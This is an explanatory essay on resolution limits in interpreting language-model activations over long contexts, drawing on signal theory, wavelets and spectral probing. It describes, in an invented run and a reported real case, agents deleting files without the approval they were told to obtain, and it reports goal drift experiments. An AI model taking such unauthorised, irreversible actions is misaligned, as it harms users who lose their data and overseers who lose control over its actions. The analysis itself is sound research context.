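# Resolution limits when explaining language model behavior across timescales in long contexts

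## Tokens, activations and timescales in a long context

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Researchers developed most of its methods for language models on short texts, such as a sentence or a single question and its answer. Models now read book-length documents and work as agents, calling tools and reading the results over dozens of steps. One agent run can produce a text of 100,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Some influences on a model's behavior are brief, such as one wrong number in a table, while others, such as a topic, a plan or a persona, last for thousands of tokens. A quantity's timescale is the number of tokens or agent steps over which it stays roughly the same. There may be a trade-off between locating precisely where something happened and detecting slow processes, and its extent depends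 on the method and the quantity it measures.

Take an invented run of 100,000 tokens. A firm asks an agent to tidy a shared drive, and four things in the record matter:

- Near token 400, the instruction: archive old files, and delete nothing without asking first.
- Near token 50,000, a tool reports that the backup holds a copy of every file. In fact the backup job stopped halfway.
- Between tokens 55,000 and 90,000, the agent's approach changes. At first it opens each file. Later it opens a few per folder, and by the end it handles whole folders by name.
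- Near token 99,900, the agent deletes a folder with the only copies of some contracts, and asks nobody.

Two explanations of the deletion may both be correct. One is based on specific tokens, and the obvious candidates are the false backup report and the instruction that should have prevented the deletion but did not. The other is based on a lasting condition, most naturally the slide into careless batch work, which no single token contains.

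The invented run is of ordinary length. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 runs by agents working on research ideas, 98.5% of the full records exceed 64,000 tokens and 29.7% exceed 128,000. The ignored instruction resembles a real accident in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent access to her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted the inbox, after working well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said, in an explanation reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent program shortens the older context to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Her case is harder to explain than the invented one because once the instruction has left the context, no score over the tokens that the model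 still reads can identify it.

The slow change of approach has a counterpart in goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. In their *Technical Report*, Arike and colleagues (2025) measured drift over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and found signs that agents become more prone to pattern-matching deeper into the context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models into the same stock-trading simulation. The system prompt demanded maximum profit, while news and messages pushed toward low emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini held to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had been steady, drifted too. Their weights were the same in both experiments, so the lasting change came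 from the preceding text in the context.

### What a model computes at each token

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, written $\mathbf{h}_t^{\ell}$, is an activation. Each layer adds something to it:

$$\mathbf{h}_t^{\ell+1} = \mathbf{h}_t^{\ell} + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}$$

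In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They note that information added to it persists unless a later layer removes it. This persistence is through the layers at one token position, and is easy to confuse with persistence along the text.

The feed-forward part works on each position alone, so content can pass between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and every head computes three vectors per token. In the gloss of *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what it offers, and the value for the content it contributes. A head compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at all positions up to $t$, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values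 in those proportions:

$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp\!\left(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key vector. The model stores the keys and values of past tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the text. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that with caching, the vectors of earlier tokens stay fixed. Unless compaction intervenes, the instruction at token 400 of the invented run has the same keys and values at token 99,900 as it had at the start, and only the queries from later tokens are new. An instruction can therefore have no effect for 50,000 tokens and then govern the next action, even if no activation in between carried it.

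Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that in Llama 3 70B the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. In a model of the same shape, the prediction at token 100,001 would draw on 64 million.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows a model of this family retrieving information from earlier in its context. The researchers gave it short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one character believes a container holds. In one such story, the correct answer might be coffee and the other drink beer. A second story had new drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers, and its correct answer was tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second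 run into the first. When they copied it from a layer beyond 56, the model output "tea", so the last token already held the answer itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the last token held a pointer, roughly "the drink that came first", which the model used to retrieve a drink from the original story. The effect held across 80 stories, but each was only a few sentences long, so the experiment establishes the mechanism but not how often models rely on it across 100,000 tokens.

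A model can look back at earlier tokens and also carry their content forward. Attention writes material from earlier tokens into later activations, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) emphasizes, and a later token can read it from there instead of from the source. A late activation therefore mixes information about the current token, content from earlier tokens and pointers to earlier positions. Experiments have to determine whether it also holds slowly changing states of its own. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), for example, found emotion representations that are local to a token position and that the model tracks over time by attending back to them.

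### Four instruments

A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. If it succeeds on new data, the activations contain that information in a simple form, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers, and a training penalty keeps most of them at zero for any given token. The model may depend on parts of the activation that the sum leaves out.

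Attribution scores each part of the input, or each earlier step, by its contribution to an output. Versions that need little compute use the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes when that part or step changes slightly. This gives a first-order estimate, which can be inaccurate for large changes.

In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation and reruns the model. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to an average, while patching, as in the coffee and tea experiment, replaces it with one from another run. Interventions give the most direct evidence of causation, but each one normally requires a separate pass through the model. Intervening at every position and layer of the invented run would take eight million passes in an 80-layer model.

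### Three axes that share the name "time"

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats time as token position. It examines how the activation at one token relates to those before it, and finds that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of its variance. Beckmann and Butlin call this axis "token-time", and the invented run is 100,000 tokens long on it.

Other papers use the same vocabulary of time to describe depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treat the residual stream as a system that evolves over the layers, and define its "velocity" as the size of the change from one layer to the next. They acknowledge that transformers lack the built-in temporal dynamics of recurrent networks. Their main measurements come from the last token of passages between 100 and 500 characters long, so they don't capture slow change along a text. *Depth-Wise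 Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats each layer as one step of a discrete-time system. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) also uses "time" to mean depth, but puts the word in quotation marks. The two meanings are easiest to confuse when the method comes from signal processing. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) applies a wavelet transform, a standard tool for separating fast from slow change, to the path of a single token through the layers. A slow component in that analysis varies gradually over a few dozen layers, but may belong to a word that matters for only one token.

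The remaining axis is the agent step, one round of reasoning, action and result. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi et al., 2026) applies it to an agent in a simulated home. Told to put a roll of paper next to the toilet, the agent goes to the right room and searches the shelves, but midway it invents a drawer that does not exist, and it fails the task. The final score shows only that the agent failed. Finding where it went wrong requires a label for every step, which the researchers get by sampling many continuations from each step and seeing how well they end.

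The number of tokens per step varies, because one tool result can be thousands of tokens long and the next only ten. A process that recurs at a regular interval of steps can therefore be spaced quite irregularly in tokens.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, distinguish between layer depth, token position and agent step. They recorded activations from two models at every fifth token and at five depths, over 22,714 coding runs with a median of 52 steps and 36,000 tokens. They then used linear probes to predict whether the program under repair currently passes its tests. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.83, which is the probability that it ranks a random passing case above a random failing one (guessing gives 0.5). The signal was weakest at the first layer and strongest in the middle. Probes could also predict the outcome of later edits better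 than chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead. The test result changes slowly across tokens because it can change only when the agent edits the code, which happens twice in a median run. "The model represents this early" could therefore refer to an early layer, token or step, and the study reports separate results for depth and steps.

### Three kinds of limit

"Resolution limit" can also mean a mathematical limit on measuring a signal, a statistical limit on detecting it in noise, or a causal limit on dividing responsibility among causes. Evidence on filters and wavelets bears mostly on the mathematical limit, evidence on probes and long-input classifiers mostly on the statistical one, and evidence on attribution on the causal one. A finding about one limit does not carry over to the others.

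The mathematical limit exists even in noise-free data. Suppose a feature rises and falls every 2,000 tokens in one run and every 2,500 in another. Over a stretch of 100 tokens, both curves are close to straight lines, and we can't reliably tell which is which without knowing more about their shape. A longer stretch separates them, but the measurement then describes the whole stretch rather than a particular place in it. Signal theory gives an exact bound on this tradeoff.

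Noise imposes a statistical limit. Suppose each token's reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ tokens then has noise $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of a lasting shift of size $\mu$ to the noise is $\mu\sqrt{n}/\sigma$. If $\mu = 0.1\sigma$, the shift equals the noise after 100 tokens and is ten times the noise after 10,000. A spike of $5\sigma$ on a single token is easy to see on its own, but in an average over 10,000 tokens it shrinks to a twentieth of the noise. Longer averages therefore make lasting shifts easier to detect and brief spikes harder. This trade-off applies to any single average, but a researcher who has stored the activations can compute both short and long ones, although the extra comparisons produce more false alarms.

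Real activations are also far from independent, so long runs provide less evidence than their length suggests. Silva and colleagues collected 22.4 million activation vectors but only 79,480 edits. Even counting each run's starting program, about 220 vectors share each label on average, and all the runs come from 1,231 tasks. They kept runs of the same task from appearing in both training and test data. Long examples are also expensive to collect and train on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where inputs reach a million tokens, training on long contexts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

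The causal limit would remain even with exact measurements and unlimited data. Suppose the agent in the invented run deletes the folder only because it has both read the false backup report and slid into batch work. Removing either cause would save the contracts, so testing them separately attributes the whole deletion to each, and the total is twice the actual effect. Now suppose the agent had copied the backup report into its own notes at token 70,000. Removing only the original or only the copy would change nothing, because the other would remain, so the same tests would attribute no effect to either. The slide into batch work is even harder to test this way, because it consists of thousands of tokens, and removing any one of them would probably not change the outcome.

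*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) accordingly allows an answer to be either a single primary cause or a structured chain of several steps. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared attribution on a simple classification task with attribution on agent runs. Feature rankings were stable on the classification task. On the agent runs, the scores showed which kinds of behavior were associated with success overall, but did not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular failure. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further and argues, without measuring it, that some failures of agent systems cannot be reduced to a sum of explanations of their components. The deleted folder illustrates this with just two causes.

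## What signal theory says about locating fast and slow changes

A single feature, such as one entry of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or the output of a probe, has a value at every token. The list of these values, $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(N)$, is a signal, with token position in place of time. Frequency measures how fast the signal varies. A feature that rises and falls once every 2,000 tokens has a frequency of 0.0005 cycles per token, and one with a period of 2,500 tokens has a frequency of 0.0004. The highest frequency that can be distinguished is 0.5, which is the frequency of a feature that alternates between high and low from one token to the next. A faster wave would produce the same list as some slower one, because there are no values between tokens to tell them apart.

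Fourier analysis rewrites the whole signal as a sum of waves. To get the amplitude at frequency $\nu$, multiply the signal by a wave of that frequency and add up the products:

$$\hat f(\nu) = \sum_t f(t)\, e^{-2\pi i \nu t}$$

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine in a single expression. Mallat (2008) points out in *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing* that such a wave extends along the entire axis, so every amplitude depends on the signal at all times. In the invented run, the false backup report near token 50,000 would slightly change the amplitude at almost every frequency, and no single amplitude would show where the report was.

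In *Theory of communication. Part 1* (1946), the physicist Dennis Gabor objected that a plain record over time assumes sharply defined instants and that Fourier analysis assumes infinitely long waves, while a listener hears a certain pitch at a certain moment. For a description between these extremes, he used a window, a bell-shaped curve $g$ centered on one position. The analyst multiplies the signal by $g$, which fades out everything far from that position, and computes the frequencies of what remains.

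### The Gabor bound

How sharp can such a measurement be? Scale the window so that its squared values add up to one. Then $|g(t)|^2$ behaves like a probability distribution over positions, and $|\hat g(\nu)|^2$ like one over frequencies. For a window centered on zero in both, the spreads are the standard deviations

$$\sigma_t^2 = \int t^2\,|g(t)|^2\,dt, \qquad \sigma_\nu^2 = \int \nu^2\,|\hat g(\nu)|^2\,d\nu,$$

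and they obey the Gabor bound:

$$\sigma_t\,\sigma_\nu \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

Mallat proves it with frequency in radians, where the constant is 1/2, and dividing by $2\pi$ converts it to cycles. The proof is short. The frequency spread of a window depends on its slope, because steep sides need high frequencies: $4\pi^2\sigma_\nu^2 = \int |g'(t)|^2 dt$. For a real-valued window, Schwarz's inequality then gives

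$$4\pi^2\,\sigma_t^2\,\sigma_\nu^2 = \int t^2 g^2\,dt \int (g')^2\,dt \;\ge\; \left(\int t\,g\,g'\,dt\right)^2 = \frac14 .$$

The last step is an integration by parts, which turns $\int t\,g\,g'\,dt$ into $-\tfrac12\int g^2\,dt = -\tfrac12$. Only a Gaussian, possibly multiplied by a wave, reaches the bound.

Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe the relation as a property of all functions and their Fourier transforms. It therefore doesn't depend on quantum physics, although the same mathematics describes the position and momentum of an electron. It doesn't depend on noise either. Xia (2025) contrasts Gabor's theory with Claude Shannon's 1948 communication theory, which takes a more statistical view.

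Now return to the two features with periods of 2,000 and 2,500 tokens. Their frequencies differ by 0.0001, so a window that separates them needs a frequency spread of about half that, 0.00005 cycles per token. The bound requires

$$\sigma_t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4\pi \times 0.00005} \approx 1{,}592 \text{ tokens.}$$

About 95% of the weight of a Gaussian window with this spread falls within 3,100 tokens on either side of its center, so the measurement draws on about 6,200 tokens, or roughly three cycles. It can show that a 2,000-token cycle was present around token 60,000, but it can hardly show whether the cycle began at 60,000 or 61,000. A window with a spread of 10 tokens locates changes more precisely but separates frequencies poorly. Its frequency spread is at least 0.008 cycles per token, so a measurement with it can hardly distinguish a constant from anything with a period longer than about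 126 tokens.

The theorem applies to functions of a continuous variable, whereas a text is a sequence of separate tokens. The difference is negligible for windows many tokens wide, but it matters at the shortest scale. A window of exactly one token has no spread in position and a frequency spread of 0.29 cycles per token, so the product is zero. The lower bound of $1/(4\pi)$ therefore does not hold at that scale, although one token still carries no information about frequency.

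The bound applies to the analyst's window. But *Beyond Position* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2024) interprets attention heads as making a similar trade-off, and *Beyond Sinusoids* (Zeris, 2026) presents a position encoding designed to meet the bound exactly.

### Dividing the plane of position and frequency

The time-frequency plane resembles a musical score, in which time runs horizontally and pitch vertically. Daubechies (1990), in *The Wavelet Transform, Time-Frequency Localization and Signal Analysis*, takes this comparison from the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Each windowed measurement covers a rectangle on the plane, $\sigma_t$ wide and $\sigma_\nu$ high, and the Gabor bound sets its minimum area.

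The plane has room for a limited number of independent measurements. Gabor called an area of 1/2 a logon and treated it as one unit of information, according to Information Philosopher. (The constant differs from $1/(4\pi)$ because it depends on how one measures width.) Since frequencies run from 0 to 0.5, a text of $N$ tokens covers an area of $N \times 0.5$ and has room for $N$ logons, the same as the number of readings. Rearranging the rectangles cannot produce more information than those $N$ values contain. However, Daubechies notes that Gabor's original scheme, with Gaussian windows spaced as widely as this count allows, makes reconstruction of the signal unstable. Practical schemes with such windows let them overlap.

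A fixed window has the same rectangle everywhere. If it is wide enough for a drift over thousands of tokens, it blurs a single wrong number, and if it is narrow enough for the number it cannot resolve the drift. The geophysicist Jean Morlet had this problem with the waves that seismologists send underground. At high frequencies they lasted too long to separate the echoes of thin, closely spaced layers, so, as Mallat recounts, Morlet thought of making the high-frequency waves shorter. A wavelet $\psi$ is a short wave with an average of zero, and the analyst stretches it by a scale $s$ and shifts it to a position $u$:

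$$\psi_{u,s}(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\;\psi\!\left(\frac{t-u}{s}\right)$$

Stretching a wavelet by a factor of $s$ multiplies its spread in position by $s$ and divides its central frequency and frequency spread by $s$. The rectangle formed by these two spreads is wide and flat for slow changes and narrow and tall for fast ones, but its area stays the same. This lets wavelets "zoom in" on sudden events, in Daubechies's phrase.

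A wavelet basis suits text if fast patterns are brief and slow patterns are long, but it handles a sustained fast rhythm poorly. Suppose one feature peaks every 12 tokens throughout a long table and another peaks every 13. A fixed window with a spread of 25 tokens can separate them. A standard wavelet basis divides frequencies into octaves, each covering a factor of two, and these periods are only about a ninth of an octave apart, too close for it to separate. *Time Meets Frequency*, a chapter of Mallat's book, shows the same limitation in a test signal that contains a brief high-frequency burst and a tone with falling pitch. Where the two occur together, the fixed window separates them, while the wavelet transform blends them into an interference pattern. Other bases divide the time-frequency plane differently, and some algorithms choose the division to fit a given signal, but none can use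 rectangles smaller than the minimum area.

### The Haar transform on eight tokens

Alfréd Haar constructed the oldest wavelet in 1910. It is $+1$ over the first half of an interval and $-1$ over the second, and its transform needs only averages and differences. Stollnitz, DeRose and Salesin (1995) introduce it in *Wavelets for Computer Graphics* with the four values 9, 7, 3, 5. The pairs have averages 8 and 4, and half-differences (first minus second, divided by two) of 1 and $-1$. Repeating the step on 8 and 4 gives an overall mean of 6 and a half-difference of 2. The original values can be rebuilt from 6, 2, 1 and $-1$, since $6+2+1=9$, $6+2-1=7$, $6-2-1=3$ and $6-2+1=5$.

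Suppose a feature has the value 1 for four tokens and 3 for the next four. The two values in each of the four pairs are equal, so the finest details (the half-differences) are zero. The pair averages are 1, 1, 3, 3, so the details at the next level are also zero. Only the last comparison, between an average of 1 and an average of 3, gives a nonzero detail, $(1-3)/2 = -1$. That detail and the mean, 2, describe the whole signal. The table compares this case with two small variations.

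| Values at the eight tokens | Mean | Detail over 8 tokens | Details over 4 tokens | Details over 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, −1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |

In the second row the step comes one token later, and three details are nonzero instead of one. The feature makes the same jump in both rows, but at a different place relative to the fixed grid of pairs and fours. One extra token at the start of a document could therefore make a change that looked slow look partly fast. The first row is also misleading, because the jump from 1 to 3 happens between neighboring tokens but appears only at the slowest scale.

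Computing the differences at every position, instead of only on the grid, fixes this problem. *Time Meets Frequency* describes such a transform as translation invariant, meaning that when a pattern moves, its coefficients move with it and keep their values. Both versions of the step then have a finest detail of $-1$ exactly at the jump. But the transform is redundant, with $N$ overlapping numbers at every scale.

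The third row adds a spike of height 4 at the seventh token. This changes the finest detail by 2, the next by 1 and the coarsest by 0.5, and it raises the mean by 0.5. An analyst who looked only at the coarsest detail, now $-1.5$, would conclude that the feature had risen by 3 between the two halves, when the lasting rise was 2. A spike of height $h$ changes the detail over $n$ tokens by $h/n$, so this one would contribute only 0.004 over 1,024 tokens, but a large enough spike can look like a slow change at any scale.

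Comparing scales helps to tell a step from a spike. When differences are taken at every position, a clean step from 1 to 3 has a detail of $-1$ over two, four and eight tokens, while the detail of a lone spike halves each time the window doubles. *Time Meets Frequency* shows isolated sudden events on a plot of position against scale, where they appear as cones of large coefficients that narrow toward the event as the scale shrinks.

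### What the bound leaves open

The Gabor bound limits how sharply a window can respond. An analyst who knows the form of the signal in advance can do much better. Suppose the feature is known to be a single pure wave around zero, without noise. Any three neighboring values then satisfy

$$f(t-1) + f(t+1) = 2\cos(2\pi\nu)\, f(t),$$

so three tokens are enough to calculate a frequency that the window could fix only with some 6,200. This breaks no theorem, because the assumption supplies what the window would have had to measure. It is also useless in practice. For periods of 2,000 and 2,500 tokens the cosine is 0.9999951 and 0.9999968, and noise of a few millionths of the feature's value would hide the difference.

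Dating a step is a more realistic case. Suppose a feature sits at one level, jumps by $\Delta$ at an unknown token and stays at the new level, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each reading. If long stretches on both sides have made the two levels known, the analyst can try every possible date and keep the one with the smallest squared error. A date that is wrong by $m$ tokens adds $m\Delta^2$ to the squared error on average, and noise makes this penalty vary with a standard deviation of $2\Delta\sigma\sqrt{m}$. The penalty exceeds its own variation once

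$$m > \frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

A jump of twice the noise can be located to within a single token, but the lasting shift of $0.1\sigma$ from the earlier noise example can be located only to within 400 tokens. Averaging over 10,000 tokens made that shift ten times as large as the remaining noise, so we can be quite certain that it happened while its timing stays uncertain by several hundred tokens. This limit comes from noise alone, and a larger jump removes it. The slide into batch work in the invented run is harder to locate because it happens over 35,000 tokens and not at a single point.

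Super-resolution can recover detail finer than the measurements seem to allow by using prior knowledge of the signal, which can be less specific than a formula. Mallat describes it for signals that are a sum of a few elements from a known dictionary. Those elements must be sufficiently different from one another, and he calls super-resolution difficult and often unstable outside favorable cases.

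A second gap in the bound is probably more important for language models. The argument so far concerned one number per token, and an activation has thousands. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a slow quantity $a_t$ along a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and a fast quantity $b_t$ along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$, both of length one:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = a_t\,\mathbf{u} + b_t\,\mathbf{v}$$

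Then $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t$ is the slow quantity at token $t$ and $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t$ is the fast one. Computing them requires no averaging over tokens, so the bound does not apply to them. Silva and colleagues trained probes on coding agents to read a slowly changing fact, whether the program passes its tests, in roughly this way.

A single reading gives the current value of $a_t$, but establishing that $a_t$ changes slowly takes many tokens. Somebody also has to find $\mathbf{u}$, usually by training on long records. Real directions also overlap, since a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions and they cannot all be perpendicular. If the angle between $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is 80 degrees, the simple reading of $a_t$ also picks up 17% of $b_t$, so a strong spike in the fast quantity would appear in the reading of the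 slow one. A small correction removes this error for two known directions, but with a large dictionary the analyst again depends on only a few entries being active at once. Whether models keep their slow and fast content apart in this way has to be tested empirically, because it does not follow from signal theory.

### Short records and filters that use only the past

The length of a record, $N$ tokens, limits how slow a change it can resolve. *Time Meets Frequency* restricts the wavelet transform to scales between the spacing of the samples and the length of the record. Anything slower ends up in the overall average. A process with a period of a million tokens completes only a tenth of a cycle in the invented 100,000-token run, so it looks like a steady drift, or like a constant if the run falls near a peak.

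Even below that limit, slow processes leave few observations. A condition that lasts 50,000 tokens can occur at most twice in a run of 100,000. If the system prompt sets a persona that never changes, the persona's effect on a feature is constant, and researchers can't distinguish it from the feature's ordinary baseline within one run. They can isolate the effect by comparing runs with and without the persona.

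Wide wavelets extend past the ends of the record. Mallat's algorithms handle this in a common way, by treating the signal as periodic, which puts a text's last token next to its first. If the feature has drifted from 1 to 3 over a run, the calculation then includes a jump from 3 back to 1 that never happened. The slowest coefficients are the most affected because their wavelets are the widest.

All the windows so far used tokens on both sides of a position. That works for studying a finished run, but a monitor that could stop an agent can use only past tokens. After a sudden step, a plain average over the last 1,000 tokens takes 500 tokens to reflect half of the change, and monitors that average classifier scores over a long input are delayed in the same way. A shorter average reacts sooner but is noisier. For the shift of $0.1\sigma$ to be three times the noise, the monitor needs 900 tokens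 from after the change, whatever filter it uses. Some filters offset the delay by extrapolating the recent trend, but this amplifies noise and overshoots when the trend stops.

The model has the same restriction, since attention at token $t$ covers only positions up to $t$. If a feature reflects a conclusion the model can draw only from accumulated evidence, such as that the user is a beginner, the feature rises some time after the conclusion becomes true. A filter that uses only past values adds further delay.

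### Theorems and choices of method

Some of these restrictions hold for any method. No window can do better than the Gabor bound, no calculation on $N$ tokens can by itself distinguish two processes that agree on those tokens, and no filter can react to an unforeseeable change before it happens. Mallat also proves that a window limited to a finite stretch cannot have zero response over a whole interval of frequencies. Every practical window is finite, so some fast variation always leaks into a measurement of slow change.

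Researchers can control the amount of leakage through their choice of window. A plain moving average is a rectangular window, and *Time Meets Frequency* lists its strongest unwanted response at 13 decibels below the main one, or 5% of the main response's power. The Blackman window, which tapers smoothly to zero at both ends, reduces this to less than two millionths. But its main response is nearly twice as wide, so it separates neighboring frequencies less well than a rectangular window of the same length.

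A filter that isolates slow change by removing all frequencies above some limit also produces ripples around every sudden step. Mallat shows that their height is a constant fraction of the step, however high the limit. If the filter keeps only periods longer than 1,000 tokens, the largest ripples lie 500 tokens before and after the step. The filtered curve therefore starts to move hundreds of tokens before the step, and a researcher could mistake this for a slow internal state that anticipates the event. Running the same filter on an artificial step would reveal the error.

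The trade-off between finding a one-token spike and detecting a weak lasting shift applies only to a single average, since the same values can be averaged again over a different length. A method makes the trade-off permanent if it discards the individual values, for instance by storing only one average per thousand tokens to save space.

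## Frequency filters applied to activations along the text

Filtering a language model's activations along the text goes back to *Language Through a Prism* by Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020). They worked with BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time and, unlike the models behind today's agents, attends to tokens on both sides of each position. Its activation at each token has 768 numbers, which they call neurons.

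Take one neuron and list its values over a text of $N$ tokens, $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites this list as $N$ weights, one for each of $N$ cosine waves:

$$f_k = x_0\cos\frac{\theta_k}{2} + x_1\cos\frac{3\theta_k}{2} + \dots + x_{N-1}\cos\frac{(2N-1)\,\theta_k}{2}, \qquad \theta_k = \frac{\pi k}{N}$$

The index $k$ runs from 0 to $N-1$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle by which wave $k$ advances at each token. The wave with index 0 is constant, so its weight is proportional to the neuron's average activation over the text. Higher indices correspond to faster waves. The DCT is closely related to the Fourier transform, but it reflects the signal at each end of the text instead of treating it as periodic, which avoids a false jump there.

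Tamkin and colleagues filtered each of the 768 neurons by setting all weights outside a chosen band of indices to zero and inverting the transform. This gives every token a value again, but the values now change along the text only at the speeds that the band allows. They then trained a probe on the filtered activations, one token at a time. They compared five bands, from LOW to HIGH, on three tasks, which were to predict the part of speech of a word, the dialog act of an utterance in a phone call (such as an apology or a hedge), and the topic of a post from one of 20 internet newsgroups.

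Probes predicted part of speech best from the HIGH band, though still less well than from the unfiltered activations. They predicted dialog acts best from the MID band, about as well as without a filter. They predicted topic best from the LOW band, and clearly better than from the unfiltered activations. A probe for BERT's own task of filling in masked words performed across the bands much like the part-of-speech probe, which suggests that this task mostly depends on local information.

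### The periods, recomputed

By the paper's own formula, the wave with index 8 has a period of 128 tokens in a 512-token text, not the 32 tokens the paper reports. A cosine completes a cycle when its angle has grown by $2\pi$. The angle of wave $k$ grows by $\pi k/N$ per token, so a cycle takes $2N/k$ tokens, which is 128 for $N = 512$ and $k = 8$. The paper gets 32 by giving index 8 a frequency of 16 and dividing 512 by 16. But wave $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over the text, so its frequency is half the index, not double. The paper's rule would also give the fastest wave a period of half a token, although one value per token cannot show any period under two tokens.

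| Band | Label in the paper | DCT indices | Printed period (tokens) | Period from the formula (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | word | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2.0–7.9 |
| MID-HIGH | clause | 34–129 | 2–8 | 7.9–30 |
| MID | sentence | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| MID-LOW | paragraph | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| LOW | document | 0–1 | 256 and over | 1,024 and the constant |

The probe accuracies are still valid, because the filters select indices, not periods. But most of the timescales attached to them were about four times too short. The "sentence" band (MID) has periods of 31 to 114 tokens, longer than most sentences and closer to a short paragraph, and the "paragraph" band runs from a quarter of the input to all of it. The labels can still be defended on the basis of half-cycles, since a neuron that is high throughout one sentence and low throughout the next takes two sentences to complete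 a full cycle. Half-cycles in the MID band last 16 to 57 tokens, a plausible range for sentences, but the printed numbers don't follow that convention either. The periods also depend on input length, and index 8 really would have a period of 32 tokens in a 128-token text.

Band names are a poor guide when comparing papers. *FourierQK* (2026), which builds a frequency filter into a model's queries and keys, calls a cycle of about 60 tokens "paragraph-scale", but each of its tokens is a single character, so 60 tokens make about one line of print.

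### Learned filters and the effect of averaging

Five fixed bands are a coarse instrument. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Spectral Probing*, let the probe find the useful frequencies itself. Each of 512 frequencies gets a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these weights together with the probe while the language model stays frozen. For a shorter text the method shrinks the list of weights to fit, which keeps each weight attached to roughly the same period in tokens. (The paper describes the fastest wave as completing a cycle at every token. By the formula it completes half of one.)

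On English BERT they first repeated two of the earlier experiments with slightly different data:

| Activations | Part of speech (% correct) | Topic (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 95.8 | 41.3 |
| LOW | 21.9 | 71.2 |
| MID-LOW | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| MID | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| MID-HIGH | 48.6 | 5.6 |
| HIGH | 90.6 | 5.6 |
| Learned filter | 95.9 | 72.1 |

Guessing among 20 topics gives about 5% accuracy, so the three faster bands held almost nothing that a linear probe could use to identify the topic. For part of speech, the learned filter favored fast frequencies but also kept some slower ones, presumably because the surrounding sentence resolves words whose part of speech is ambiguous.

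The next experiment used a multilingual BERT on seven tasks in German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Filtering made little difference on the three tasks that label single words (part of speech, grammatical relations and names). On the four tasks that label a whole text, it raised accuracy from 62.9% to 67.1% at judging whether an answer fits a question, from 57.4% to 64.3% on sentiment, from 27.1% to 37.2% on the product category of a review, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at telling whether one sentence follows from another. For a given task, the filters learned for different languages overlapped by 94 to 98%, even between Japanese and English.

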